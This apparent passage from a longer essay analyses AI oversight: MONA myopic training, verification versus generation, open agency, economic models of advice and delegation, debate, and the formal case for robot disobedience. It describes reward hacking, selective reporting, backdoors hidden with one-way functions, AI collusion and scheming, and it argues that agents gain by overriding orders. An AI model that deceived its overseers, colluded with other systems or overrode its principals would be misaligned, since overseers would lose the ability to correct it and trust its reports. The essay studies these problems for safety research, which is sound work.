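Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA will miss both harmful strategies and excellent ones that people can't understand. Their example of a likely loss is Move 37, a surprising and brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo. They argue that giving up such strategies for safety makes sense when outcomes are hard to score correctly and nobody can be confident of spotting a dangerous plan.

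They did not think this was yet true in January 2025, and advised against training the systems of the day with MONA because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could probably detect and correct cheating. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warned that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the cheating that the monitor misses survives.

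However, a mild version of the method was already common. Lindner pointed out to Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is nearly MONA, since it typically optimises one response at a time. The choice of whether to accept the limit therefore mainly concerns agents that carry out long tasks.

### Whether the trade buys as much safety as it promises

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training leaves much of the danger in place. In an example that Filan recounts, an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves it because she imagines the finished book selling well, not realising that the book would be propaganda for AI. Her approval rewards the AI now for a result she expects later, which restores the incentive that MONA was supposed to remove.

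Lindner accepted that such a strategy could score best under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it, because every early step would have to look good to the overseer for its own sake. Filan was less sure. He imagined an AI system that makes chemicals and stumbles on one that leaves him slightly woozy and content. If he approves of it because he pictures his future self approving, each slightly stronger version will earn more approval. Lindner had no argument that MONA would prevent this and said it depended on how likely such cases are.

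Their discussion did establish that the method fails only when the overseer foresees a result that looks good but doesn't see what is wrong with it. Suppose an agent proposes tidying the clinics' appointment records, and the lead correctly predicts that the number of missed appointments will fall. If she doesn't realise that the agent will do this by relabelling missed appointments as cancellations, she will approve. She would have had no reason to approve if she had been unable to predict the effect on the figures, and she would have refused if she had understood the relabelling.

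This is a problem for anyone who hopes to raise the limit by improving forecasts alone. A planner who gets better at predicting results, but not at understanding how they come about, may be easier to fool. Lindner thought this combination would be rare in a person thinking a plan through, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

Another objection is that myopic training throws away useful evidence. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can wait for the answer before rewarding or penalising the agent, but an overseer using MONA has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Defenders reply that nobody can wait a century to give feedback, so somebody has to forecast the long-term effects anyway, and they would rather not leave this to the agent. This reply is good for effects a century away, but weak for an email that might get an answer within the hour. The overseer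 could wait for the answer before she rates the email, but outcomes would then influence her approval again, with the risk seen in the loan experiment.

Critics also ask why imagining an outcome and rating it should be safer than looking at the real one. Defenders reply in part that people also judge actions on grounds other than the expected outcome. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles to collect points, and a person rating each action would have objected whatever the score. But a person giving out rewards by hand would probably have objected too. And when a plan is new to the overseer, she may have little to judge it by except the results she expects. Defenders concede much of this where the agent is more intelligent than its overseer. They expect overseers to remain more intelligent than their agents with the help of other AI systems, so their case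 depends on Christiano's first answer to the ceiling.

Both sides accept that a system trained in short steps may still think far ahead. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes one incentive for multi-step cheating but can't guarantee that an agent won't cheat for some other reason. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more specifically, in his report *Scheming AIs*, that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that reach beyond its training episodes, even if those episodes are short, as long as they are meant to induce long-term optimisation. Non-myopic approval arguably fits that description, since it rewards short steps for their long-term usefulness. If Carlsmith is right, the approval term that makes a myopic agent useful also brings back some of the risk.

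How much capability MONA sacrifices is just as uncertain. Lindner guessed that it could produce systems well above human level, good enough to automate research on AI safety, though less capable than ordinary training might produce with a well-specified reward. He also said his team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but had not managed them. Filan suggested measuring the limit by training a Go program on approval ratings from a strong amateur and seeing how much better than that player it becomes. Lindner liked the idea, and Filan thought an enterprising graduate student could do it.

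## The case that people can choose plans they could not have written

Farquhar and colleagues would give up moves like AlphaGo's Move 37 for safety. Other researchers hope to keep such moves, because people can often recognise a good result without knowing how to produce it. An amateur Go player who could not have found Move 37 can still see who won the game.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme based on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. In *reward modelling*, a user gives feedback on what an agent does, a second model learns from the feedback what the user wants, and that model's scores then train the agent. If the assumption holds, users can train agents to do things they could not do themselves.

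Leike and colleagues contrast this with methods where the user demonstrates the task or rates the value of each step. Those methods require the user to know roughly how to do the task well, so they usually don't produce results far above human level. MONA's approval ratings resemble this kind of feedback.

One exception to the assumption is a yes-or-no answer, which is about as hard to check as to produce because it contains almost nothing to examine. If the team lead asks an agent whether the clinics need reminders and it answers "yes", she knows little more than before. Leike and colleagues think checking becomes easier than producing again if the user also asks for an explanation. If the agent adds that most of the absent patients had tried to phone after closing time, she can check that claim.

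A bigger difficulty is that the assumption is about outcomes, and a planner usually has to choose before there are any. The lead has to choose from ten descriptions, which are harder to judge than the results she would see if she could try the ten plans at ten identical clinics.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano makes the broader claim that in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI and had argued that people couldn't check AI systems' contributions to safety research. Christiano gives little argument for his claim and adds that his main hopes for safety don't depend on it.

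Leike gives an example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every subtle bug in a large program that a model wrote. But if another model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than she could have found it.

### Many proposals and many critics

Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford, proposes the *open agency model*, a way of organising AI systems around this difference. A person states the goal, and AI models generate many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people select one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

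At the software company, the lead would ask the model for forty ways to reduce missed appointments instead of assigning it to build reminders. The list might include online cancellation and, if the model has read the old booking module, the waiting list.

In Drexler's open agency model, plans have to be written down because other systems must act on them, and he suggests rejecting poorly explained plans. The lead would therefore turn down the unexplained double-booking pattern. The model gives up the same kind of plan as MONA does and stays below the weak form of the ceiling. Its advantage is that the lead sees more of the plans she would accept but would never have thought of.

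Drexler thinks the arrangement suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which takes many skills over a long time. He accepts that a single agent may be able to drive or play board games efficiently and without causing problems. He notes that people already use AI this way for small tasks like planning a trip.

### How much a planner gains by choosing

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose the quality of the proposed plans follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. The planner rates N plans and chooses the one she rates highest. Her ratings have correlation r with true quality, so r is 1 if they track it perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

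A plan that she rates z standard deviations above average is, on average, r × z × s better than the average plan. Let e(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is how far above average her top rating will typically be. Her expected gain over picking a plan at random is then

r × s × e(N).

| Number of plans, N | e(N) | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0 |
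|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77s | 0.31s | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25s | 0.50s | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62s | 0.65s | 0 |

Suppose s is four missed appointments prevented per week. A lead with r = 0.5 who chooses from ten plans prevents about three more per week than if she had picked at random. With r = 0.2, she gains less than that even when she chooses from a thousand plans, and she would need nearly 10,000 to match that gain.

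Better judgment therefore usually helps more than a longer list. Doubling r always doubles the gain, but a lead with ten proposals would need nearly 600 to double it. More proposals can still be worthwhile when she has only a few. Going from ten to a hundred raises the gain by 63 percent, and she would have to improve r from 0.5 to about 0.81 to get the same increase from better judgment. Going from a hundred to a thousand raises the gain by only 29 percent.

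These gains are measured against the average proposal, but the strong form of the ceiling concerns the plan the lead would have written herself. Suppose her own plan is one standard deviation better than the average proposal. With r = 0.5, she needs around 30 proposals before her choice is better, on average, than her own plan. With r = 0.2, she needs about two million, and with r = 0, she should ignore the proposals. If the average proposal is better than her own plan, she does better on average even by picking at random, but that gain doesn't come from her judgment.

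Drexler's plan-writing models raise N and perhaps s, and his critic models are meant to raise r. Experiments are needed to measure how high r is for real planners.

### Where the model breaks down

The normal distribution makes very large rating errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one proposal in 200 contains a mistake the lead can't see, such as a forecast that counts every patient twice, and that this makes it look better than any sound plan. The chance of at least one such proposal is about 5 percent in a list of ten, 39 percent in a hundred, and more than 99 percent in a thousand. If the flawed plans are actually of average quality, a lead whose r is otherwise 0.5 gains 0.73s from ten proposals, 0.76s from a hundred and only 0.01s from a thousand. When errors have *heavy tails* like this, a longer list mostly makes her more likely to choose a plan she has badly overrated.

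The model also assumes that nothing is trying to exploit the lead's mistakes. If training rewards a proposer whenever she approves its plan, it will learn to propose plans that impress her, whether or not they are good. A value of r measured on ordinary plans then no longer applies. If the most impressive plans are worse than average, r is negative and every extra proposal makes the expected result worse. An adviser whose aims differ from hers would have another reason to exploit her mistakes.

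A thousand plans from one model may also share a mistake. If they are all based on the assumption that patients forget their appointments, the lead can choose only among kinds of reminder. Suppose three quarters of the variance in quality comes from something that all the plans on her list have in common. Choosing among them can affect only the remaining quarter, so the relevant standard deviation falls from s to s/2, which halves her gain. Drexler asks for diverse models, which would help, but models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistake.

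Finally, a list of options can be too long to read. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an AI system whose objective is to preserve and increase people's power, which depends on how many goals they can reliably achieve. One of their results concerns how many options the system should offer.

In their model, a person wants one particular option out of k but sometimes picks another by mistake. She gets the one she wants with probability

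p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how reliably she chooses. Apart from a discount for delay, her power is log₂(k × p^ζ), where ζ is greater than 1 and sets how much reliability counts. A longer menu lets her pursue more goals but also leads to more mistakes. Her power is greatest at about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural choice, the best menu has about 6 options for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3. An AI system that maximised an older measure of empowerment, which ignores human error, would offer as many options as possible.

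Heitzig and Potham present this as a toy model, and its numbers don't apply to the lead. Their chooser knows which option she wants but sometimes picks another by mistake, whereas the lead has to find out which plan is best. But a long list would hurt the lead too, because she would have less time for each plan. In ten hours she can spend an hour on each of ten plans or a minute on each of 600. If hurrying reduces r from 0.5 to 0.2, her gain falls from 0.77s to 0.62s despite the longer list. AI critics could cut the 600 to a shortlist, but the critics would then decide which plans she reads.

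### Why proofs are easier to judge than long-term plans

For some tasks r is close to 1. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds sudoku puzzles and websites like Instagram. Engineers take years to write such a website, but other people can quickly see whether it works.

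People can also recognise things that they can't recall, and language models show a similar gap to some extent. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones while its chance of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor. A model that almost never solves a problem can therefore learn to check solutions and still almost never solve it.

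For *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard, open-ended maths problems and then checked their own work step by step. According to human annotators, the models consistently assessed a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so only the difference between the scores is evidence of skill at checking.

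The evidence from models is also mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap on a set of factual questions, though it disputes that conclusion. It cites another in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

A proof or a piece of tested code is easier to judge than most plans because a person can check it against a clear standard straight away. Such checks can still miss errors, as when mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

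The lead can check in an afternoon that the software sends reminders at the right time. She needs months to find out whether the reminders reduce missed appointments, and perhaps years to learn whether they annoy patients into leaving. To rate the plan in advance, she has to forecast these effects, and she would need much the same forecast to write a good plan herself. The programmer in Dietterich's maze had the same problem when he assigned values to the doors.

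Some ideas look good for a long time. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives the examples of zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. People had to build and release these before the problems became clear, which sometimes took decades.

But a plan with distant results may depend mainly on facts that the planner can check now. The lead could test the idea about the phone lines by calling twenty patients who missed appointments, and she could confirm that the waiting list exists by opening the old module. She would not have thought of either plan, yet she could establish most of the case for both in a day. By contrast, a proposal to move the clinics to monthly subscriptions over five years depends on how patients and competitors will react, which she can't check now.

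### Whether checking is easier in general

According to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, also by Wentworth, the common intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a class of problems called NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. Wentworth points out that this shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. In his counterexample, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it stops.

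One reply is that a person who delegates can refuse anything she can't check. If she asks for a program that stops and can't follow the one she receives, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Drexler similarly advises rejecting poorly explained plans. The counterargument from Wentworth's side is that an adversary would look for a program that only seems clear to her.

The two sides also disagree about how reliably checking must catch errors. Skeptics point out that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If a missed error meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Defenders of checking respond that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a reasonable chance of catching bad work.

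They add that a security flaw may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. One of them looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks when shown them. But confirming every reported flaw doesn't show that there are no others.

In the later post, Wentworth expects that if he researched a random object in his house, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. He gives the example of a chair, desk and screen positioned so that his neck hurts hours later, when the cause is no longer obvious. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. He concludes that the incompetence of the person delegating is a major bottleneck and will remain one when people delegate to AI. The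 lead may likewise miss a feature that matters because she doesn't know to look for it.

Critics of Wentworth's post reply that he has confused "checking is easier than making" with "checking is easy". They say his chair may be bad for his neck, but he can test a chair more easily than he can build one, and one he built himself would probably be worse. This is a good reply to the strong form of the ceiling, because the lead only has to choose something better than her own plan, and a plan with hidden faults can still be better. The reply is much weaker where one hidden fault could be disastrous. Wentworth says that if even one property of an AI system is both necessary for human survival and hard to check, people can't safely rely on AI systems to get that property right.

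## The case that AI advice hides the limit

Suppose the lead at the software company stops writing her own plans and asks an AI adviser what to build. Sceptics think this changes less than it seems to. If she can tell good advice from bad, the weak form of the ceiling still applies, and her judgment limits the result. If she can't tell, she can either use her own plan or approve the advice without understanding it. Approving it may bring better results than she could have chosen herself, but then the AI is doing the planning.

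Optimists such as Drexler can accept most of this, since they would reject poorly explained plans anyway. The sceptics also warn that a lead who weighs every proposal and one who signs every proposal both leave a record of human approvals. If results improve, outsiders can't tell from that record whether the lead planned well with help or stopped planning. This matters for the safety proposals, which included a human planner because she would understand where the plan was going.

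### Choosing an expert without being one

Wentworth's *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) describes the same problem with human experts. Louis XV of France could have paid almost any price for protection from smallpox, which killed him in 1774. That year an English farmer protected his family by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. But a reward would have attracted many people selling useless cures, and the king would have had no way to pick out the farmer. Similarly, the lead can pay for forty AI advisers and still not know which of them understands dental clinics.

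The king could have tested the cures, though, and people can sometimes confirm an expert's skill without sharing it. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to her, and an adviser claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. An adviser who can't tell the balls apart has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. The test works because she knows the right answer each time and can repeat the question at once. The lead can do neither when she asks whether reminders will reduce missed appointments over the next year.

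Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, makes a stronger claim about the plans that would matter most, which are plans for a task large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. People don't currently know how to do such a task, and he argues that a plan for it would have to rely on facts that the AI had discovered and people hadn't. People therefore couldn't use their own knowledge to work out what the plan would do. In the edition published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who could study an accurate drawing and still not know why the air comes out cold.

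They could also switch it on and feel the air. A small trial can replace understanding when failure does little harm, so the argument is weak for appointment software. It is much stronger for the plans Yudkowsky is discussing, where he thinks the first serious failure would kill everyone. His standard is also very demanding, since he asks whether people could foresee *all* the effects of a plan. The lead can't do that for a colleague's plan either, but she has less reason to fear that her colleague is trying to fool her.

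### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can sign off on a decision without making it. The paper distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but executives may dominate that board, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

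In their model, a principal (here the lead) and an agent (here the adviser) each try to find out what a set of projects is worth. Let E be the probability that the lead finds out and e the probability that the adviser does. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and the adviser's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their aims agree. If she keeps the right to decide, she expects

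E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

minus the cost of her own investigation. If the adviser has the right to decide, she expects

e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B,

minus the same cost. With E and e held fixed, keeping the right to decide is worth E·e·(1 − α)·B to her. It makes a difference only when both of them know what the projects are worth and they disagree.

Suppose the lead is busy and finds out one time in ten, the adviser finds out nine times in ten, and α is 0.8. Her right to overrule the adviser is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or less than 2 percent of B. She chooses the project herself in 10 percent of cases and approves the adviser's choice without being informed herself in 81 percent. In the other 9 percent, neither knows enough, so nothing happens.

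The lead has a good reason to approve the adviser's choice. It is worth something to her, whereas if she picked a project herself without being informed, she might pick a terrible one. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to the agent. Faster AI workers bring both, because the lead gets more proposals and less time for each, so she could lose control of the plan without anyone deciding to take it from her.

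However, her approval is sensible only because the model assumes that the adviser's favourite project never harms her. In a variation, Aghion and Tirole add a project that does. Whether her approval still protects her then depends on whether the adviser's information is *hard* (she can verify it once she sees it) or *soft* (she can't). With hard information, she can refuse to sign until the adviser proves that its proposal isn't the harmful one. This protects her from the harmful project, although she still doesn't know enough to choose the best one.

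### How much a biased adviser can tell her

A lead who can't verify what an adviser tells her may still learn something from it if she knows which way the adviser is biased. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much she can learn, and *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) uses the simplest version of that model.

Suppose the lead has to decide how many weeks to spend on reminders. The right amount, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to ten weeks, scaled in the model to run from 0 to 1. The adviser knows x, but its training favoured big features, so it aims for x + b. With a bias b of 0.1, it aims for one week too many. The lead's loss is the square of the difference between the time she allots and x.

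If she believed the adviser, it would name a figure one week too high, and if she subtracted a week to correct for this, an adviser that anticipated the correction would add another. The adviser therefore can't credibly give her an exact figure, only tell her which of a few ranges x falls in. With b = 0.1 there are at most two ranges, below 0.3 and above 0.3, and she allots the midpoint of the one the adviser names, 0.15 or 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. It prefers 0.15 when x is lower and 0.65 when x is higher, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

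In general, the number of ranges N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and the lead's expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

For b = 0.1 this gives an expected loss of 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. With no advice she would allot five weeks, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the adviser decide, it always allots one week too many, and her loss is b², or 0.010. Her typical error (the square root of the expected loss) is 2.9 weeks without advice, 1.8 weeks with it and one week if the adviser decides.

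A lead who hands over the decision accepts a small, steady error in order to use everything the adviser knows. Ottaviani shows that in this model, handing over the decision is better than listening to advice whenever the advice conveys any information. He also reports a result by Bengt Holmström that the lead can do better still by letting the adviser choose any amount up to 1 − b, which here is nine weeks.

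| Bias | She decides after the best possible advice | Adviser decides | Adviser decides up to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When the adviser's bias is 0.25 or more, it can't tell her anything credible. Above about 0.29, she does better to ignore the adviser than to let it decide freely, but letting it decide within a limit is still worthwhile.

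These results only partly fit the sceptics' dilemma. The lead can't check anything the adviser tells her, but she neither ignores the advice nor obeys it. She knows the adviser's bias and allows for it, which cuts her loss by more than half. The sceptics are right, though, that in this model the best results come when the adviser does most of the deciding. The limit still leaves the lead a real job, but a smaller one than planning.

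Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) finds more generally that a principal would rather give an adviser control than ask for advice, as long as the conflict between their aims isn't too large compared with her uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for companies that rely on human sign-off, which is a veto. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che, Dessein and Kartik, describes one way that needing approval can distort advice. The adviser wants the decision-maker to pick the best project but also prefers any project to none, so it may recommend the one she is most willing to accept.

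Safety researchers could reply that they want a veto precisely for extreme conflicts. They would accept a small loss in ordinary times to be protected when one of these rare conflicts occurs.

The ranking can also reverse when the adviser has to choose what to learn. In the model of Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert who will make the decision himself learns only what he needs for his own preferred action. If he can only advise, he knows that the decision-maker will discount self-serving findings, so in some problems he learns things equally useful to both of them, and communication beats delegation. An AI adviser that decides which clinics to study is closer to this expert than to one who already knows x.

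### What happens when the bias is unknown

The model assumes that the adviser's bias is fixed and that the lead knows it. Suppose instead that the adviser has no bias nine times in ten, and the tenth time wants ten weeks too many. Its average bias is still 0.1, but the lead's expected loss from letting it decide is 0.1, which is ten times the earlier figure and worse than having no adviser. A nine-week limit would reduce the loss to about 0.025. Limits on an adviser are therefore worth more when the lead is unsure of its aims, and a planner who hands over decisions because the adviser's average bias is small is making a serious mistake.

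The model also treats both parties as strategic. Ottaviani shows that if some people take the advice at face value, an adviser that can't tell who they are will exaggerate to everyone. If p is the share of people who see through the exaggeration, the adviser reports x + b/(1 − p). Those people can work out x exactly, while the others are misled. With b = 0.1 and half the audience trusting, the adviser overstates by two weeks, and anyone who follows the advice loses 0.04. Companies that buy the same AI adviser may be in this position, and a sceptical lead would then get accurate information because naive leads follow the advice and lose by it.

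An AI adviser may not be strategic. If its estimate is always one week too high, however the lead reacts, she can subtract a week and lose nothing. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this possibility to turn the theory into a test of language models. A model that distinguishes more ranges than the theory allows reveals more than any self-interested adviser would in equilibrium. But if a company keeps training its adviser on which recommendations the lead accepts, it teaches the adviser to respond to her discounting.

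### Trust earned by a track record

A lead who can't assess a plan may be able to assess the planner's past results, which is how most people choose a surgeon. This partly avoids the dilemma, because she relies on evidence she can judge without understanding the advice.

The evidence comes slowly. Thirty successful plans in a row are still consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent. At four plans a year, the lead would need more than seven years to collect them, and by then she would probably have replaced the adviser several times. The record also covers only the plans she tried, so thirty correct recommendations about reminders wouldn't show her whether the adviser ever overlooked the waiting list.

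Repeated dealings can also give an adviser a reason to be honest. In the model above, the adviser reveals everything in a single exchange only if its bias is zero. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies an adviser and a decision-maker who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future. The adviser can then tell the truth in return for decisions that go some way towards what it wants, and the compromise favours the decision-maker. But an adviser with myopic training would gain nothing from being trusted later, so it would lack both this reason for honesty and the reason to behave well now in order to exploit that trust.

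Yudkowsky rejects track records altogether for highly capable AI because an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead people, including about how capable it is. An honest adviser and a patient dishonest one would then both produce a good record. The objection doesn't apply to plain incompetence or a steady bias, which a record would reveal.

### How an overseer comes to reward bad advice

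So far we have taken the adviser's aims as given. In practice, training shapes them, and the person who rates the advice provides the training signal. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why this can go wrong even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. The agent may have considered things while preparing its answer that the overseer never thought about.

In one example, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and shows the overseer part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but her solutions mostly don't match the agent's, so she can't tell whether that part belongs to any complete solution. In another, the agent produces pictures of cats, and the overseer wants pictures without hidden messages. She can't detect the messages, so she has to give clean and doctored pictures the same score.

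Something similar could easily happen at the clinics. Suppose the adviser looks at twelve clinics and reports only the six with the best results, where reminders cut missed appointments by a fifth. All six figures are correct, and nobody, however intelligent, could tell from them that six other clinics were left out. The lead rates this report higher than an honest one because it looks more impressive. If her ratings train the adviser, she is teaching it to leave out bad results, although she would object if she knew.

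A log of every file the adviser opened would expose this particular trick. Arbital describes a more general remedy, in which the overseer sees all of the agent's thinking, but notes that it would work only if she understood how the agent thinks.

A comment on the page points out that the Sudoku agent can prove its answer is good by showing the rest of the solution, so the overseer only has to demand it. In the picture example, there is no short proof that the picture contains no hidden message, but there may be a short proof that it does, so the overseer needs someone to tell her what is wrong with the answer. Another comment warns against simply rewarding the agent for informative disclosures, because an agent that also chooses the action will choose actions that give it plenty to disclose. It seems better to have a different adviser look for faults.

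### Rival advisers and explanations in pieces

In a proposal called *debate*, two AI systems argue for and against an answer, a person judges, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope this will let the judge settle questions far too large for her to check alone.

Suppose a plan rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels, which makes 10,000 basic facts at the bottom. The lead could never check them all. But if the plan is wrong, and each claim follows from the ten beneath it, at least one of those facts is false. The critic picks out one claim at each level until it reaches a false fact. The lead then checks that fact and judges the four steps of reasoning that led to it. The first horn of the sceptics' dilemma still holds, since she relies on her own judgment throughout, but she can assess a much larger set of plans.

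A critic would also help with the selective report. Every statement in it is true, so checking the explanation piece by piece wouldn't reveal the problem. A rival adviser with access to the same records could point out the six missing clinics, and the lead could confirm the omission in minutes.

This works only if the critic can find the fault. Arbital's other examples use a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. An agent can feed a secret input into such a function and present the result as a random string. Only the agent knows the input, so even a far more intelligent critic couldn't prove that the string wasn't random. An adviser could use the same method to hide a backdoor in the clinics' software.

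The critic must also aim to expose the fault. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems with different aims could agree to deceive people and share the gains. In his example, an AI checking another's dangerous design approves it in return for half the universe. Such a deal requires each system to verify the other's commitments, which he expects only systems beyond human level to be able to do. A more ordinary concern is that a debater may win by being more persuasive rather than by being right, which experiments can test.

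Economic theory also only modestly supports putting another party between the lead and her adviser. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) uses a formula by Goltsman and colleagues for the lowest expected loss a neutral mediator could achieve, which is b(1 − b)/3 for biases b up to 0.5. At b = 0.1 this is 0.030, barely below the 0.031 from direct advice.

The bias must be above 0.25 for the formula in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* to give a smaller loss than letting the adviser decide freely. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* likewise finds that an intermediary with the opposite bias can make advice better than delegation, but only for some degrees of disagreement.

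The main attraction of debate is that a critic can show the lead evidence, which these models leave out. How much she gains therefore depends on whether the argument ends in something she can check. Someone could settle an argument about the waiting list by opening the old booking module, but an argument about the double-booking pattern would give her nothing to check until she tried the pattern at a few clinics.

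## The case for letting AI workers challenge their subgoals

Advisers and critics usually look at a plan before the work starts. Workers learn other things about the plan by carrying it out. For example, the agent assigned to write tests comes across the waiting list. Some researchers would therefore let a worker question its instructions, or even depart from them.

### Working out what the order was for

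*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal argument for letting a worker depart from orders. It uses "robot" to mean any autonomous system. At each step, a human orders the robot to take an action, and the robot chooses which action to take. The two have the same aim, but only the human knows exactly what it is. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features (at the clinics, perhaps its cost, the missed appointments it prevents and the complaints it causes). The robot has to infer the human's weights from her orders.

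A *rational* human always orders the best action. A *noisily rational* human orders action a with a probability proportional to

e^(Q(a)/β),

where Q(a) is the action's value and β measures how noisy her choices are. (In Heitzig and Potham's model of menus, a higher β meant fewer mistakes; here it means more.) She nearly always orders the best action when β is close to zero and orders at random when β is very large. In between, she makes cheap mistakes more often than costly ones.

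The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it does what the person directing it orders. Its *autonomy advantage* is the reward it expects from its own choice minus the reward it expects from following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can do better than the person's orders only if it sometimes disobeys.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot's expected advantage is not negative in any round. Obeying every order is one of the policies open to the robot, so the best policy can't be worse than that. The best robot averages over all the weights the human might have, giving more credence to those that fit her orders so far, and takes the best action for that average. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

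Suppose the lead tells an agent, whenever a new clinic signs up, whether its patients should get one reminder or two. One of these is always worth two points more to her, but the agent doesn't know which. If β is 2, she orders the better one 73 percent of the time. If her first two orders were for two reminders and her third is for one, the third is probably a mistake. An agent that follows the majority of her orders chooses correctly 82 percent of the time after three orders and 93 percent after nine, while an obedient agent stays at 73 percent. On the third order, the agent that follows the majority disobeys about one time in five, and it is wrong in just over a quarter of those cases.

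As the orders accumulate, the robot learns the planner's preference weights and eventually obeys only the orders that are best. The gain is eventually larger with a worse planner, but it comes more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants. The theorem assumes that the robot's actions in one round don't affect the next, which is not true of most software projects.

### When the worker misunderstands the aim

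In their simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot ten actions to choose from and ten features to weigh. The robot used the weights that made the human's past orders most likely, a simpler method than averaging over all possible weights. It soon did better than an obedient robot, and its advantage approached the largest possible. It also made the same choices when the researchers gave it the wrong value of β, whereas the theoretically best robot might have chosen differently.

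The effect of getting the features wrong depended on the kind of error. A robot with extra, irrelevant features still did better than an obedient one, and was more obedient than it would have been with the right features. But a robot that lacked some of the features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than if it had followed orders.

Suppose the agent counts only cost and missed appointments, while the lead also cares about elderly patients who find text messages confusing. She orders phone calls for them, which cost more than texts and prevent no more missed appointments. Texts score better under any positive weights on cost and missed appointments, so the agent disobeys her and sends texts. It appears to be correcting her mistake when it has made one itself by ignoring the patients' confusion.

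Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. Their simple robot should almost always agree with a human's first order, because some set of weights usually makes a single order look best. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been the only one. If many don't look best under any set of weights, the robot is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

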